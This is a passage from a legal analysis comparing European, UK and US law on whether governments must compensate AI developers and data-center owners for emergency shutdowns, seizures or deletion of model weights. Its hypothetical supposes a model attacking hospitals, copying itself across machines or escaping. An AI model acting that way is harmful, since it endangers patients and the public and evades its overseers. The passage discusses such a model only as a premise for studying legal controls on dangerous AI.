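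English law traditionally recognized two kinds of personal property. "Things in possession" are physical objects, and "things in action" are rights that a person enforces by suing, such as debts. Digital assets have long been hard to fit into either category (Yang, 2025, *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*). The United Kingdom's *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*, in force since December 2, 2025, provides that a thing can be property even if it belongs to neither.

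The statute helps developers less than its title suggests. Hill Dickinson's law-firm note *Property (Digital Assets) Act 2025* points out that the statute does not define which digital assets qualify and leaves courts to decide case by case. The Law Commission's *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 has received Royal Assent* describes a "third" category of property for crypto-tokens and potentially other assets. Crypto-tokens are an easier case than weights because only one person can control a token at a time, while any number of people can hold identical copies of a file. English courts have traditionally been unwilling to treat pure information as property. A court could therefore no longer reject a developer's property claim merely because weights are neither an object nor a right to sue, but it could still reject the claim because weights are information.

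An English court ruling that weights are property would strongly support a developer's claim under A1P1, while a ruling that they are not would weaken the claim but not necessarily defeat it.

### Why it matters what kind of interference it was

Whether the state must pay for a shutdown depends largely on whether the order deprives the owner of property or only controls its use. If the order deprives the owner of property, the state must normally pay an amount reasonably related to the property's value, and it can pay nothing only in exceptional circumstances. If the order only controls use, the lack of payment counts against the state but does not by itself make the order unlawful.

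Even for a deprivation, the state need not always pay the full market price. *James and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1986) concerned a British law that let long-term tenants buy their homes for less than market value. The landlords lost because the judges accepted the law as a social reform and did not find the burden on the landlords unreasonable. In *Lithgow and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1986), the former owners of nationalized British aircraft and shipbuilding companies argued that their compensation was far too low, but the judges let Parliament set the terms unless they were manifestly unreasonable.

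*Jahn and Others v. Germany* (2005) is a rare case in which a state could take property without paying compensation. People in East Germany had inherited farmland distributed in a postwar land reform. The country's last unelected parliament made them full owners in 1990, but the reunified German state soon took the land back from heirs who had not met the old conditions for keeping it. The court found no violation because of the unique circumstances of reunification.

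These cases would be of limited help to a government that seized one company's weights. *James* and *Lithgow* concerned reforms of a whole housing system and whole industries, where legislators had to settle the price for many owners at once. Seizing one developer's weights involves no such reform, so the developer could fairly argue that it should get close to full value. A government would do better to cite a 2025 English national-security case. The British government had ordered a company to sell a business, and the Court of Appeal held that A1P1 gave the seller no automatic right to full market value, according to Casemine's *No Automatic Right to Full Market-Value Compensation for NSIA Divestment Orders*. But the seller in a forced sale at least receives a price from the buyer.

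The government's best precedent on control of use is *Fredin v. Sweden (no. 1)* (1991). Swedish authorities revoked the owners' permit to extract gravel from their land and paid them nothing. A law passed several years before the owners began investing allowed the authorities to revoke such permits without compensation after ten years. The Court found no violation. If a European country passed a shutdown law for data centers, a developer that bought chips afterward would be in a similar position.

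### Where deprivation begins

The European Court of Human Rights looks at what has actually happened to the property, so a state can deprive someone of property without formally taking ownership. In *Papamichalopoulos v. Greece* (1993), the Greek navy had taken over several families' land and built a base on it, and the families could no longer enter the land, sell it or leave it to their children. The court treated this as expropriation even though Greece had never formally expropriated the land.

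But some measures that look like deprivation count as control of use. The Court usually treats confiscation this way, along with the demolition of illegal buildings and, in a Belgian case, the compulsory slaughter of diseased cattle. Confiscation obviously takes away a possession, as the Court's guide acknowledges, so this classification is a little artificial. It reflects the idea that the state is enforcing a rule about how people may use property rather than acquiring something it wants.

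Courts can treat innocent owners differently. In *B.K.M. Lojistik Tasimacilik Ticaret Limited Sirketi v. Slovenia* (2017), Slovenia permanently confiscated a haulage company's lorry because someone else had used it to traffic drugs. The European Court of Human Rights treated the confiscation as a deprivation of property. An American court would probably be less sympathetic, since an innocent wife in *Bennis v. Michigan* lost her share of the family car without compensation. If officials permanently confiscated a colocation operator's equipment because of a tenant's model, the operator would therefore have a better argument in Europe than in the United States.

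### How much can a state restrict without paying?

The case that best shows the limits of control of use concerns a family grocery in Sopron, Hungary. László Vékony's family had sold tobacco there since 1994, and it made up about a third of turnover. In September 2012 Hungary made tobacco sales a state monopoly to reduce smoking by minors. About 42,000 outlets had sold tobacco, but the state granted only some 6,800 new licenses and gave existing sellers no priority. On April 23, 2013, Vékony learned that he would not receive a license. The decision gave no reasons, and he could not appeal it. He had to stop selling tobacco by July 14, and the shop then closed because the rest of the business was unprofitable.

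In *Vékony v. Hungary* (2015), the Strasbourg court unanimously found a violation. It held that the license was a possession, rejecting Hungary's argument that nobody could have a protected right to go on selling a product that harms other people. The court treated the loss of the license as a control of use and accepted that the state had wide discretion over public health. But it concluded that the burden on Vékony was excessive because he had broken no law, had less than three months to adjust to losing a business of nearly 20 years, and received no compensation.

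The ruling about harmful products could help an AI developer. In the United States, a government might defeat a takings claim at the outset by showing that the owner never had a right to use its property in a dangerous way. In Strasbourg, the owner still has a possession despite the danger, although the danger weighs heavily in the government's favor. Vékony's compliance with the law would also help a developer accused of no wrongdoing, but less so if the developer had tested its model carelessly, because the judges can consider an owner's negligence.

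Hungary had to pay only €15,000 for all of Vékony's losses and €6,000 for his legal costs. Two of the judges, Spano and Kjølbro, explained in a separate opinion that the money for lost business was meant to cover the profit he would have made during a reasonable transition period. On that view, a state that closes a business too suddenly must compensate the owner for the missing transition period, but not for the loss of the business itself.

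In *Pannon Plakát Kft and Others v. Hungary* (2022), Hungary lost again over a law banning roadside advertising hoardings outside built-up areas. The judges considered that the owners could not use the hoardings for any other business. AI chips differ if the government bans only one model, since they can run others. If it bans all computing at the site, the chips are more like the hoardings, at least until the owner can move or sell them.

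### The Dutch coal plants

The most comparable large industrial shutdown to reach a European court on these grounds is the Dutch phase-out of coal-fired power. A 2019 law requires all coal plants to stop burning coal by 2030. Two German companies sued. RWE owned two of the four remaining plants and Uniper owned one (Insurance Journal, 2022). RWE claimed €1.4 billion and Uniper claimed €1 billion (Climate Litigation Database), and both argued that the ban was a form of expropriation. They also said that the Dutch government had invited them to build the plants (Mining Weekly, *Energy giants lose bid to win compensation for forced coal plant closures*, 2022).

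The Hague District Court rejected all the claims in three judgments on November 30, 2022. Levashova (2023) notes in *Climate Litigation and Responsible Business Conduct in the Dutch District Court* that the companies relied on the property guarantee in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights as well as A1P1. The court followed much the same steps as the European Court of Human Rights. It accepted that the law interfered with the companies' property but found the interference lawful and proportionate.

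The companies seem to have lost mainly because they had about ten years to adapt and could have foreseen the ban. According to IISD's *Dutch court denies compensation to RWE and Uniper*, it was clear that the government would act if the plants did not cut their emissions very sharply before 2020. The invitation to build the plants did not change the outcome. GAVC Law's *Dutch court denies RWE, Uniper damages for coal phase-out* (2022) adds that the judges came from the court's commercial chamber, so critics could not easily dismiss them as environmental campaigners.

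DutchNews.nl (2022) reported that both companies were considering an appeal, and a district court's ruling carries less weight than one from a higher court or from Strasbourg. Still, a government could cite the judgments to defend a gradual phase-out of some kind of AI system. Developers have had plenty of public warning that states may restrict dangerous models, just as power companies had warning about carbon emissions. That reasoning gives less support to an emergency closure, because a developer would have a few hours to adapt instead of a decade. But the developer in our hypothetical case could switch its servers back on after a month, whereas the Dutch coal ban is permanent.

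RWE also brought an arbitration in Washington under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that this claim was inadmissible under EU law, according to *RWE’s arbitration case against Dutch state over coal ban inadmissible* by SOMO, a group that campaigns on multinational companies. SOMO put the Dutch state's arbitration costs in the RWE and Uniper cases at €5.4 million. A foreign data-center owner might try a similar claim under another investment treaty, but an owner from another EU country could face the same objection.

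### The 30-day closure

Suppose our hypothetical case arose in a European state. The servers and the lease are possessions, and the order plainly interferes with them. The order is a control of use because the developer still owns everything and will get the use of it back, so the outcome depends on whether the order strikes a fair balance.

The government has a much stronger case if the model is attacking hospitals. The state's case is usually stronger when a measure is temporary, and this month-long shutdown costs the developer between 1.6 and 3.5 percent of what its servers will earn over their remaining life. A fair rent for the month would be about $72 million on our middle estimate, a large sum but not obviously an excessive burden for a company that can afford a 100-megawatt site. The developer also created the model, which helps the government's case even if the developer broke no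 law.

Its best argument would be that officials could have done less. The judges give governments considerable room to choose, but they may ask whether a milder measure would have worked and whether the authorities considered one. If engineers had isolated the model after five days, officials would need a good reason to keep the harmless models off for another 25. A court could find that the closure was fair at first but became excessive. On the same estimate of about $2.4 million a day, an unjustified final ten days would mean up to $24 million in lost rent. A European court might award less, since in *Vékony* the judges chose a lump sum they considered equitable instead of calculating the loss precisely.

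The operator would probably have no claim worth bringing over those 30 days, because its tenant keeps paying rent. The owner of another data center that officials closed by mistake would have a much stronger claim, because that owner did nothing to cause the danger and the judges consider whether a measure singled out particular owners.

A developer has a stronger claim if the order has no end date, because the burden grows every month and the judges count uncertainty itself against the state, as they did in the Stockholm owners' case. After two years, the developer would have a strong claim if nobody had told it what it must do to reopen, and a stronger one if it also could not ask for a review.

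### The seizure of the weights

If officials permanently keep the last usable copy of the weights, the developer can no longer use, sell or license them, much like the Greek families with their land. That looks like a deprivation, so the state should normally pay an amount reasonably related to the weights' value. The government would reply that the confiscation enforces a safety rule and is therefore a control of use. That argument would be more convincing if the developer had broken a rule, but nobody has shown that it did, and the Slovenian lorry case suggests that permanent confiscation from an innocent owner is a deprivation.

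Compensation might still be low, both because the model is dangerous and because a European legislature has more freedom than Congress to set it below the market price. If officials also took the weights of the harmless models, they would struggle to justify either the seizure or low compensation.

A temporary seizure is more likely to count as a control of use, but it could still violate the Convention. In *Pendov v. Bulgaria* (2020), investigators kept a server that a man used for his work for about seven and a half months while they looked into other people's suspected offenses. The Strasbourg court found a violation and noted that the investigators could have copied the information they needed and returned the machine. Officials who want weights only as evidence should probably do the same. If they want to stop the model from running, they can't return the hardware with the model still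 on it, but they could erase the model first.

Deletion is as hard to classify in Europe as in the United States. The developer loses the weights completely, which suggests a deprivation. But a government could compare erasing a dangerous model to slaughtering diseased cattle, which the judges in the Belgian case treated as a control of use and did not require payment for. Copying the weights while leaving the developer its own file would interfere less, and the developer would probably need to show that the copy had leaked or had cost it business.

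### How the results compare with US law

The table covers cases in which the danger was real and a statute authorized each act. It omits the emergency defenses that might excuse an American government from paying.

| Act | US Takings Clause | A1P1 |
|---|---|---|
| 30-day closure, owner keeps possession | Probably no payment | Probably no payment |
| 30-day closure, officials occupy the building | Payment very likely | Depends on fair balance |
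| Closure with no end date | Serious claim once losses are large | Serious claim, especially without time to adjust or a review |
| Permanent seizure of the last copy | Payment likely, at market value | Payment likely, but possibly below market value |
| Deletion of the weights | Uncertain | Uncertain |

American and European law differ most on occupation. In the United States, even a month's occupation would probably be a taking. Under A1P1, it would probably not be a deprivation, because it does not end anyone's ownership. European judges would consider it when assessing how severe the measure was. The European approach seems more sensible, since the developer's loss is the same whether or not officials move in, but it makes the result harder to predict.

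European owners may do better than American owners when the loss is moderate and the state has behaved badly. American owners have lost takings cases after their property fell in value by 75 percent or more. Vékony lost a third of his turnover and his shop then failed, but the short notice, the unexplained refusal and the lack of any appeal were what made his case so strong. An American court would have considered most of those complaints under due process, separately from the question of payment.

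## How do emergencies and poor procedure change the answer in Europe?

An emergency makes it easier for a European government to justify a shutdown without compensating the owner, but careless procedure can lose the government a case it would otherwise win. Judges weigh urgency as part of the fair-balance test and give governments more latitude when lives are at risk. The Convention has no separate rule for property like the American doctrine of public necessity, so even if the government proves there was an emergency, the owner can still argue that the burden was excessive.

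The best guides to how much latitude governments get are cases about sick animals, unsafe meat and a closed harbor.

### Sick animals

In *Chagnon and Fournier v. France* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights found no violation where French authorities had slaughtered two farmers' sheep to stop foot-and-mouth disease from spreading. As the English Court of Appeal recounted in *Secretary of State for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs v LJ Fairburn* (2024), the measures covered only one kind of animal and lasted only as long as the outbreak required. France had also compensated all affected farmers on the same terms. One farmer received 84.5 percent of the losses that official experts had estimated, and the other 72 percent.

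The owner did much worse in *S.A. Bio d'Ardennes c. Belgique* (2019). Belgium ordered a beef producer to slaughter 253 cattle because of brucellosis, a disease that causes cows to miscarry and can spread to people. The company had failed to report or test a series of miscarried calves. After the first slaughter, it was supposed to keep cattle off the infected farm until inspectors cleared it, but it brought in 76 new animals overnight. Under Belgian law, the state normally paid farmers part of the value of slaughtered cattle, but not if they had broken the disease rules, so it refused the company's claim for about €275,000.

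The judges unanimously found no violation. The company did not deny breaking the rules, and it could restock once inspectors lifted the restrictions. It had also recovered about €84,000 from a disease-control association whose mistakes had contributed to the loss.

In both cases the Strasbourg court treated the slaughter as a control of use, even though the animals were dead. In the Belgian case, the court reasoned partly that the company still owned the carcasses and could sell the meat. The trial judge in the English litigation said the carcasses in the French case would have had no value to the farmers. The French case is the better precedent for a government that deletes a dangerous model, because a deleted file has no resale value either.

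But neither case is good authority for deleting an innocent developer's weights without compensation. France had covered most of the farmers' losses. The Belgian government told the court that a farmer who obeyed the rules could have recovered up to 85 percent of replacement value, including the money from the meat.

*Fairburn* shows how much can depend on the classification. In the severe bird-flu outbreak of 2021, British officials condemned whole flocks and aimed to start killing them within two days, but sometimes took far longer, in one case 14 or 15 days. Many birds that were healthy when condemned caught the disease and died in the meantime. The government paid only for birds that were still healthy at slaughter, so its delays reduced what it owed.

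The farmers won in the High Court on the meaning of the statute, but the Court of Appeal reversed. On A1P1, both courts held that condemning the birds was a control of use and that the scheme struck a fair balance. The High Court judge added that she would have found the lack of payment disproportionate if it had been a deprivation, so her A1P1 ruling depended on the classification.

A data-center owner could face a similar loss if officials ordered it to leave its servers untouched until an inspection, and the dangerous model wiped the harmless ones before the inspection took place. The owner could fairly reply that the judges in *Fairburn* relied on the special nature of animals, which can catch diseases and die at any time. That reply would be weaker if the model copied itself from machine to machine, because it would then spread rather like an infection.

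The British government compensates owners for healthy birds that officials cull, according to its *Poultry valuation tables*, updated in October 2025. Legislators could adopt a similar rule for shutdowns and compensate owners for harmless models that officials destroy along with a dangerous one.

### A trade that became illegal overnight

In March 1996, British scientists advised the government that people might be at risk from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease. Eight days later ministers banned the sale of meat from cattle heads for food, and the ban took effect the next day. It ended the business of a few small firms that bought heads from slaughterhouses and cut off the meat. Nine of them complained in *Pinnacle Meat Processors Company and 8 Others v. the United Kingdom* (1998), and six had stopped trading altogether.

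The European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened cases for the court, rejected the complaint by a majority. It accepted that the firms had done nothing unlawful. But they still owned their premises, vehicles and tools, and could sell them or use them for other work. The government had also bought unsold beef at 65 percent of its earlier value, and six of the firms had received more than £430,000 between them.

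The firms got nothing for their main loss, which was future income. Accountants valued the first firm at £1.3 million on its expected earnings, although its net assets were worth only about £129,000. The Commission gave little weight to the higher figure, because the scare had already damaged the market for beef and a firm's goodwill always rises and falls with its market. A government could make the same argument about an AI developer, whose customers might leave a model that had hacked into hospitals even if officials had not switched it off.

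The firms also complained that farmers, slaughterhouses and renderers had received much more help. The Commission allowed this because the government was supporting businesses essential to the beef industry. By the same reasoning, a government that closed several data centers might compensate a cloud company that runs hospital systems but not an AI developer.

### A harbor closed for four months

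*O'Sullivan McCarthy Mussel Development Ltd v. Ireland* (2018) is the closest of these cases to a temporary shutdown. The company collected young mussels in Castlemaine Harbour, County Kerry, and moved them to another part of the harbor to grow. In December 2007 the EU's highest court ruled that Ireland had let fish farms operate in protected areas without properly assessing their effect on wildlife. Ireland responded by banning the collection of young mussels at 24 sites. The company learned of the ban on June 6, 2008, three days before the season was to open and a month after it bought a boat for €1 million.

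The government got permission to reopen the harbor on October 5, but by then predators had eaten most of the young mussels. Mussels take two years to grow, so the company had none to sell in 2010 and estimated its lost profit at €289,599. An Irish trial judge awarded it €275,000, but the Supreme Court overturned the award by three votes to two, according to the Irish Examiner's *Mussel firms’ €400k order for damages is overturned*.

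The European Court of Human Rights also ruled against the company. The ban was temporary, and the company could go on harvesting mature mussels, so its profits for 2008 did not suffer. The judges were not convinced that the later loss was unavoidable, because the Irish courts had heard conflicting evidence about whether the company could have bought young mussels elsewhere. The company then tried and failed to take the case to the court's Grand Chamber, according to The Irish Times' *Irish mussels producer fails in bid to bring European appeal*.

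A developer could lose for similar reasons. If a 30-day closure made it miss a training deadline and lose a customer a year later, it would have to show that it could not have rented chips elsewhere in the meantime. It would have a stronger argument about the order's scope, because the closure in our hypothetical case stops everything at the site, including the harmless models.

The company's purchase of the boat counted against it. The judges expected a commercial operator to take special care over legal risks, and the European Commission had been suing Ireland over these rules since 2004. This reasoning seems harsh for a small mussel company, which could not have known how the case would end or which sites the government would close. The same reasoning would be much easier to apply to a large AI developer that bought more servers after regulators had opened an inquiry into its model.

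The Irish case is also the best European precedent for a purely precautionary halt. A study completed in 2011 found no reason to expect that mussel fishing would disturb the harbor's wildlife, so the ban had probably prevented no harm. This did not help the company, because the judges accepted that EU law required the minister to keep the activity closed until somebody had proved it safe, even if nobody had shown a risk. A government that halted AI training while it wrote safety rules would need a statute with an equally clear standard. Judges might also be less patient if nobody was working on the assessment, whereas Ireland had put Castlemaine first in line and reopened it before any other sea-based site on the list.

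### Businesses closed in the pandemic

European owners who challenged COVID-19 closures had little more success than American ones. In *Toromag, s.r.o. and Others v. Slovakia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights rejected as inadmissible the complaints of companies that had to close under Slovakia's health measures.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice reached a similar result under national law in March 2022. A hotel and restaurant in Brandenburg had closed to the public for about two weeks in spring 2020, although nobody had found the virus there. The owner had already received €60,000 in emergency aid. The court held that the state owed nothing more and left it to the legislature to decide how to help businesses through the pandemic.

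These rulings support briefly closing even a site where nothing has gone wrong. As in the United States, the support would be weaker for closing a single data center.

### Which facts made the difference?

The table adds the Hungarian tobacco seller, who won, to the owners who lost.

| Case | Measure | What the owner recovered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Chagnon* | Slaughter of sheep | 72% or 84.5% of estimated losses | No violation |
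| *Bio d'Ardennes* | Slaughter of 253 cattle | Meat value, and about €84,000 from a third party | No violation |
| *Pinnacle* | Permanent ban on a trade, at a day's notice | 65% of the value of unsold stock | Inadmissible |
| *O'Sullivan McCarthy* | Partial ban for four months | Nothing | No violation |
| *Vékony* | Permanent loss of a license, at under three months' notice | Nothing | Violation |

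These five cases suggest a rule, though they are too few to prove it. A state can often stop an activity for a few months without compensating the owner. If the measure is permanent, the state usually needs to have paid some compensation, unless the owner broke the rules or had years of warning, as the owners of the Swedish gravel pit and the Dutch coal plants did. Vékony had not broken the rules or had years of warning.

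The meat processors lost, although they had even less notice than Vékony. Urgency partly explains this, since ministers had just learned that beef might carry a fatal disease, whereas Hungary was reorganizing a trade whose dangers had been known for decades. Hungary had also given the licenses to other people and never told Vékony why he did not get one.

In our hypothetical case, the 30-day closure most resembles the Irish ban and is shorter. The permanent seizure is closer to *Vékony*, because the developer has broken no law and officials keep the weights without warning. The attack on the hospitals would justify acting quickly, but it would be a poor reason for never compensating the developer.

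### Would a formal state of emergency help?

Article 15 of the Convention lets a government derogate from (temporarily suspend) some of its duties, including those under A1P1 but not the ban on torture. It can do so only in a war or other "public emergency threatening the life of the nation", and only as far as the situation strictly requires. It must also notify the Secretary General of the Council of Europe.

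In *Lawless v. Ireland* (1961), the European Court of Human Rights described the required emergency as a crisis that affects the whole population and threatens the organized life of the community. An attack on a few hospitals might not qualify, but a model shutting down power grids across a country would be a stronger case. A government would not always have to wait for the damage, since the court accepted in *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009) that the threat of a terrorist attack could be enough. Britain still lost that case because it detained foreign suspects without trial while leaving British suspects free.

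A1P1 probably allows a month-long closure without derogation, so derogating would add little to the government's defense. About ten European states derogated during the pandemic, and most of the others closed businesses without doing so.

It might help more with procedure, for example if courts could not sit or officials had to postpone hearings for weeks. But it would rarely justify a refusal to pay, because although an emergency may require officials to take the weights immediately, it hardly ever prevents them from paying compensation a year later, when the danger has passed and there is time to work out the value.

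### When procedure decides the case

The European Court of Human Rights expects a state to give owners a reasonable chance to challenge what it does to their property, even though A1P1 does not mention hearings. A state that does not give them that chance can lose even when it had a good reason to act.

*Megadat.com SRL v. Moldova* (2008) concerned Moldova's largest internet provider. In 2003 the telecoms regulator canceled the company's two licenses because it had not reported a change of address in time. The regulator had found comparable failings at dozens of other companies, but only Megadat.com lost its licenses, and the business closed. The Moldovan courts considered little beyond whether the company had missed the deadline. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation because the punishment was far too harsh for the mistake, the regulator had singled the company out, and the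 Moldovan courts had not weighed the consequences.

If ten data centers had the same gap in their safety paperwork and officials closed only one, the officials would have to explain why. A good reason would be that only that site was running the dangerous model.

*Capital Bank AD v. Bulgaria* (2005) is more useful for a real emergency. In 1997 Bulgaria's central bank revoked Capital Bank's license because it considered the bank insolvent. The courts that then wound up the bank treated this finding as binding, so nobody independent examined whether it was right. The Strasbourg judges accepted that authorities may sometimes have to act against a bank quickly and without warning to protect its depositors or the financial system, but said the bank should have had a real chance to contest the decision afterward. They found violations of both A1P1 and the right to a fair hearing, without deciding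 whether the bank had been solvent.

An AI shutdown could easily go wrong in the same way. A government might let a technical agency certify that a model is out of control, and judges might feel unqualified to question that finding. Under *Capital Bank*, a court has to be able to examine the evidence behind the certificate. A European version of the AI Kill Switch Act could probably keep the rule that a minister's silence counts as a refusal, if the developer could then get a prompt, full court review.

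The lack of a hearing does not always matter, however. The mussel company complained that officials had never let it make its case before the closure. The European Court of Human Rights replied that it could not see how a hearing would have led to a better or quicker result. The court might say the same about the first few days of our hypothetical case, when everyone agrees that the developer's model is attacking hospitals. It would not say so if officials had closed an operator's building by mistake, because one phone call could have prevented the error.

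### Machines that officials keep too long

Two cases about seized computers show that a lawful seizure can become unlawful with time. In *Smirnov v. Russia* (2007), police took a lawyer's computer while investigating other people, and the authorities kept it for more than six years. The judges pointed out that the computer was not the instrument or product of any crime. Investigators wanted only the information on it, which they could have copied. In *Pendov v. Bulgaria* (2020), the authorities kept a server for about seven and a half months. Investigators never examined it, and prosecutors did little about the owner's requests to have it back.

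These owners did better than American owners in comparable cases. AmeriSource, a drug wholesaler, received no compensation under the Takings Clause when its goods expired while held as evidence. A European court would ask whether investigators still needed the goods.

If officials removed a data center's servers to study an incident, the two cases would give the owner a strong argument for getting the hardware back within weeks, especially since AI chips lose value quickly. The cases would help a developer less in recovering the weights of the dangerous model, because the weights are the source of the danger, whereas the lawyer's computer only held evidence. Officials would still have to keep checking whether they needed to hold the weights, and answer the developer's requests.

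An owner can also recover money for bad procedure more directly in Europe than in the United States, where Ralls won a fairer process but did not get its wind farms back. The European Court of Human Rights can award damages for a violation of A1P1, but only for losses the violation caused. If a proper review would have kept the site closed anyway, the owner might win the case and receive very little.

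### The United Kingdom

British courts were once more generous than American ones to owners whose property was destroyed in an emergency. In 1942, British forces blew up oil installations near Rangoon, in Burma, before the Japanese army could capture them. The facts were almost the same as in *Caltex*, the American case about terminals in Manila, but in *Burmah Oil Co. v. Lord Advocate* (1964), the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, held by three votes to two that the government had to pay. The government had acted under the royal prerogative, the powers the Crown holds without a statute. The majority thought the public should bear the cost of property the Crown deliberately sacrificed for everyone's benefit, but not of damage done in the fighting itself.

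A year later, Parliament passed the War Damage Act 1965, which abolished the common-law right to compensation for property that the Crown lawfully damages or destroys during a war or in contemplation of one. The Act also covered past events, so Burmah Oil received no compensation even though it had won its case.

The Act does not cover peacetime emergencies. If ministers used the prerogative to destroy a company's model weights in peacetime, the owner could still cite *Burmah Oil*. But ministers would be more likely to act under a statute, and its terms would then largely determine what compensation they owed.

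A1P1 would make it harder for Parliament to do the same thing again after an AI shutdown. In *Pressos Compania Naviera S.A. and Others v. Belgium* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights held that shipowners' negligence claims over accidents involving pilots were possessions, and that Belgium had violated A1P1 by passing a law that retrospectively wiped them out. But under the Human Rights Act 1998, British judges can only declare an Act of Parliament incompatible with the Convention, not strike it down, so a developer that lost its claim this way might have to go to Strasbourg for compensation.

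If Parliament had passed no AI law, British ministers would most likely use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. It lets the government make temporary regulations in an emergency that threatens serious damage to human welfare, which includes loss of life and disruption to health services, energy supplies or communications. A model attacking hospitals would qualify, but a forecast that a model will escape within months probably would not, because the emergency must have happened, be under way or be about to happen.

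The regulations can allow officials to requisition, confiscate or destroy property "with or without compensation". They can also prohibit specified activities, which could include running a model. Ministers must be satisfied that existing law is insufficient and that each measure is proportionate to the emergency. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. During the pandemic, the government relied on public-health laws instead of these powers.

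Human rights law limits ministers' power to act "without compensation." Ministers must state that the regulations are compatible with Convention rights, and the regulations cannot amend the Human Rights Act. The regulations count as secondary legislation under that Act, so a court can quash them if they breach A1P1, which it could not do to an Act of Parliament.

A regulation that closed our hypothetical data center for 30 days without payment would probably survive a legal challenge. One that let officials permanently confiscate the weights of harmless models without payment probably would not, unless the government could show that compensation was available some other way. Deletion carries the greatest risk of an irreversible mistake, because the end of the regulations does not undo what officials did under them. A developer whose only copy was deleted could ask a court only for money.

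## Does fear of legal challenge stop officials from acting?

Fear of legal challenge probably delays some officials, but there is little direct evidence of this. Governments have also ordered very large emergency closures that courts or inquiries later found unlawful.

An official considering whether to order a data center to shut down might fear paying damages personally, leaving taxpayers with a large bill, having a court block the order, or being blamed for a false alarm. Under American law, federal officials face almost no risk of paying damages personally. The other three risks remain, and a legislature would need a different remedy for each.

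### Can an owner make officials pay personally?

In *Mitchell v. Harmony* (1851), a merchant won damages from the army officer who had taken his goods. An official who closed a data center today would be much less likely to be held personally liable.

Suppose our developer sued the Secretary of Homeland Security personally over the 30-day closure. If it alleged an ordinary civil wrong, the Attorney General could certify under the Westfall Act of 1988 that the Secretary had acted within the scope of the job. The United States would then replace the Secretary as the defendant. This substitution would often end the claim, because Congress has not agreed to pay damages for officials' policy judgments, or for a careful attempt to carry out a statute that later proves invalid.

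The developer could instead allege that the Secretary had violated the Constitution. In *Bivens v. Six Unknown Named Agents* (1971), the Supreme Court let a man seek damages from federal narcotics agents who had searched his home and arrested him. The Court allowed two more kinds of claim, in 1979 and 1980, and has refused to add any since. In *Wilkie v. Robbins* (2007), a Wyoming ranch owner said that federal officials had harassed him for years because he would not give the government a right of way across his land. The Court refused to let him sue them for damages under the Constitution.

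In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the Court went further and told judges to reject a new kind of claim if there is any reason to think Congress is better placed to decide whether to allow it. An emergency order about a dangerous AI model would raise national security questions, which the Court already treats as such a reason.

State and local officials are easier to sue because a federal statute, Section 1983, allows damages claims against them. But qualified immunity protects them unless earlier law had clearly established that their act was illegal. No court has ruled on a shutdown of this kind, so an owner would struggle to find a close enough precedent.

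Even officials who lose lawsuits rarely pay the damages themselves. For *Police Indemnification* (2014), law professor Joanna Schwartz examined civil-rights cases against police in 44 large jurisdictions from 2006 to 2011. Officers contributed 0.02 percent of the more than $730 million that plaintiffs received, and their employers paid the rest. The study covered only police, but a state would have much the same reasons to protect technology regulators.

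Officials can still face discipline, hostile questioning and years of litigation. Some may also hesitate because they don't know how well the law protects them, a problem training could solve fairly cheaply.

### Does a public bill make governments careful?

The usual economic argument for compensation is that a government will use private property too freely if it pays nothing for it, a mistake economists call fiscal illusion. On our middle estimate, a 30-day closure costs the owners $72 million in lost rental value. If the government pays none of that, officials may order closures that do much less than $72 million of good.

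Daryl Levinson, a law professor, challenged this argument in *Making Government Pay* (2000). Companies care about having to pay because their owners want profits, but officials mostly care about votes, approval and power. Public money affects their choices only if spending it hurts them politically. $72 million is about 22 cents per person in the United States, and hardly anyone will change a vote over that. The agency may not notice the expense either, because the Judgment Fund would normally pay it.

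Levinson also argued that compensation might lead to more takings. Owners who face large losses have a strong reason to organize against a measure, but they may not bother if they expect full payment. A promise to pay AI developers could therefore make a shutdown law easier to pass and use.

Compensation can also distort decisions because the government doesn't collect money from the people it protects. If a model has a 5 percent chance of causing $2 billion of damage, the expected damage is $100 million, so a $72 million closure is worthwhile for the public. But an official who looks only at the agency's budget sees a $72 million cost and no income, and may decide to wait.

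Levinson's critics think he underestimated the effect of lawsuits. Myriam Gilles's *In Defense of Making Government Pay* (2001) argued that suits over constitutional violations expose facts that embarrass officials and push them to change their practices. Christopher Serkin argued in *Big Differences for Small Governments* (2006) that local governments do respond to takings liability. A small town can't spread a large award over many taxpayers, and its homeowners watch their property taxes closely.

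Events in Hill County, Texas, support Serkin's argument. The county repealed its data-center ban soon after a developer sued, and its leaders cited the risk to taxpayers. But the county attorney had also warned that the county lacked the power to impose the ban, so commissioners may have been just as worried about losing on that point. Other localities now face similar pressure. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center developers begin suing local jurisdictions behind bans and moratoriums* describes claims that officials exceeded their authority and violated due process.

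Levinson seems more persuasive about a federal shutdown, and Serkin about one ordered by a county or small city. A Secretary who closed one data center would worry more about a congressional hearing than about the cost to the Treasury.

### London, 1666

American judges have long told a story about an official whose fear of a lawsuit led to disaster. Chief Justice McKean told it in the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania's *Respublica v. Sparhawk*, when he rejected Sparhawk's claim to about £919 for flour that American forces had moved and the British then captured. McKean said that the Lord Mayor of London had refused to have forty wooden houses pulled down during the Great Fire because he feared liability for trespass. For the same reason, the Lord Mayor would not let anyone remove the furniture of lawyers who were away from their chambers. McKean said that half the city burned as a result.

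The story is weak evidence. McKean was writing 122 years after the fire and took the story from a history by Lord Clarendon, who was Lord Chancellor when the fire happened. Samuel Pepys, a naval official who carried the king's order to pull down houses, gave a different account in his diary. When he found the Lord Mayor around midday on the first day, the mayor complained that he had been pulling down houses, but that people would not obey him and the fire was spreading faster than his men could work. Fear of liability may have delayed demolition by some hours early in the fire, but it can't easily explain what happened after the king gave the order.

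McKean used the story to support denying compensation, but it supports that position poorly. The Lord Mayor supposedly feared having to pay the owners personally. A promise of public compensation would have removed that fear just as effectively as a rule that nobody had to pay them.

### New Orleans, 2005

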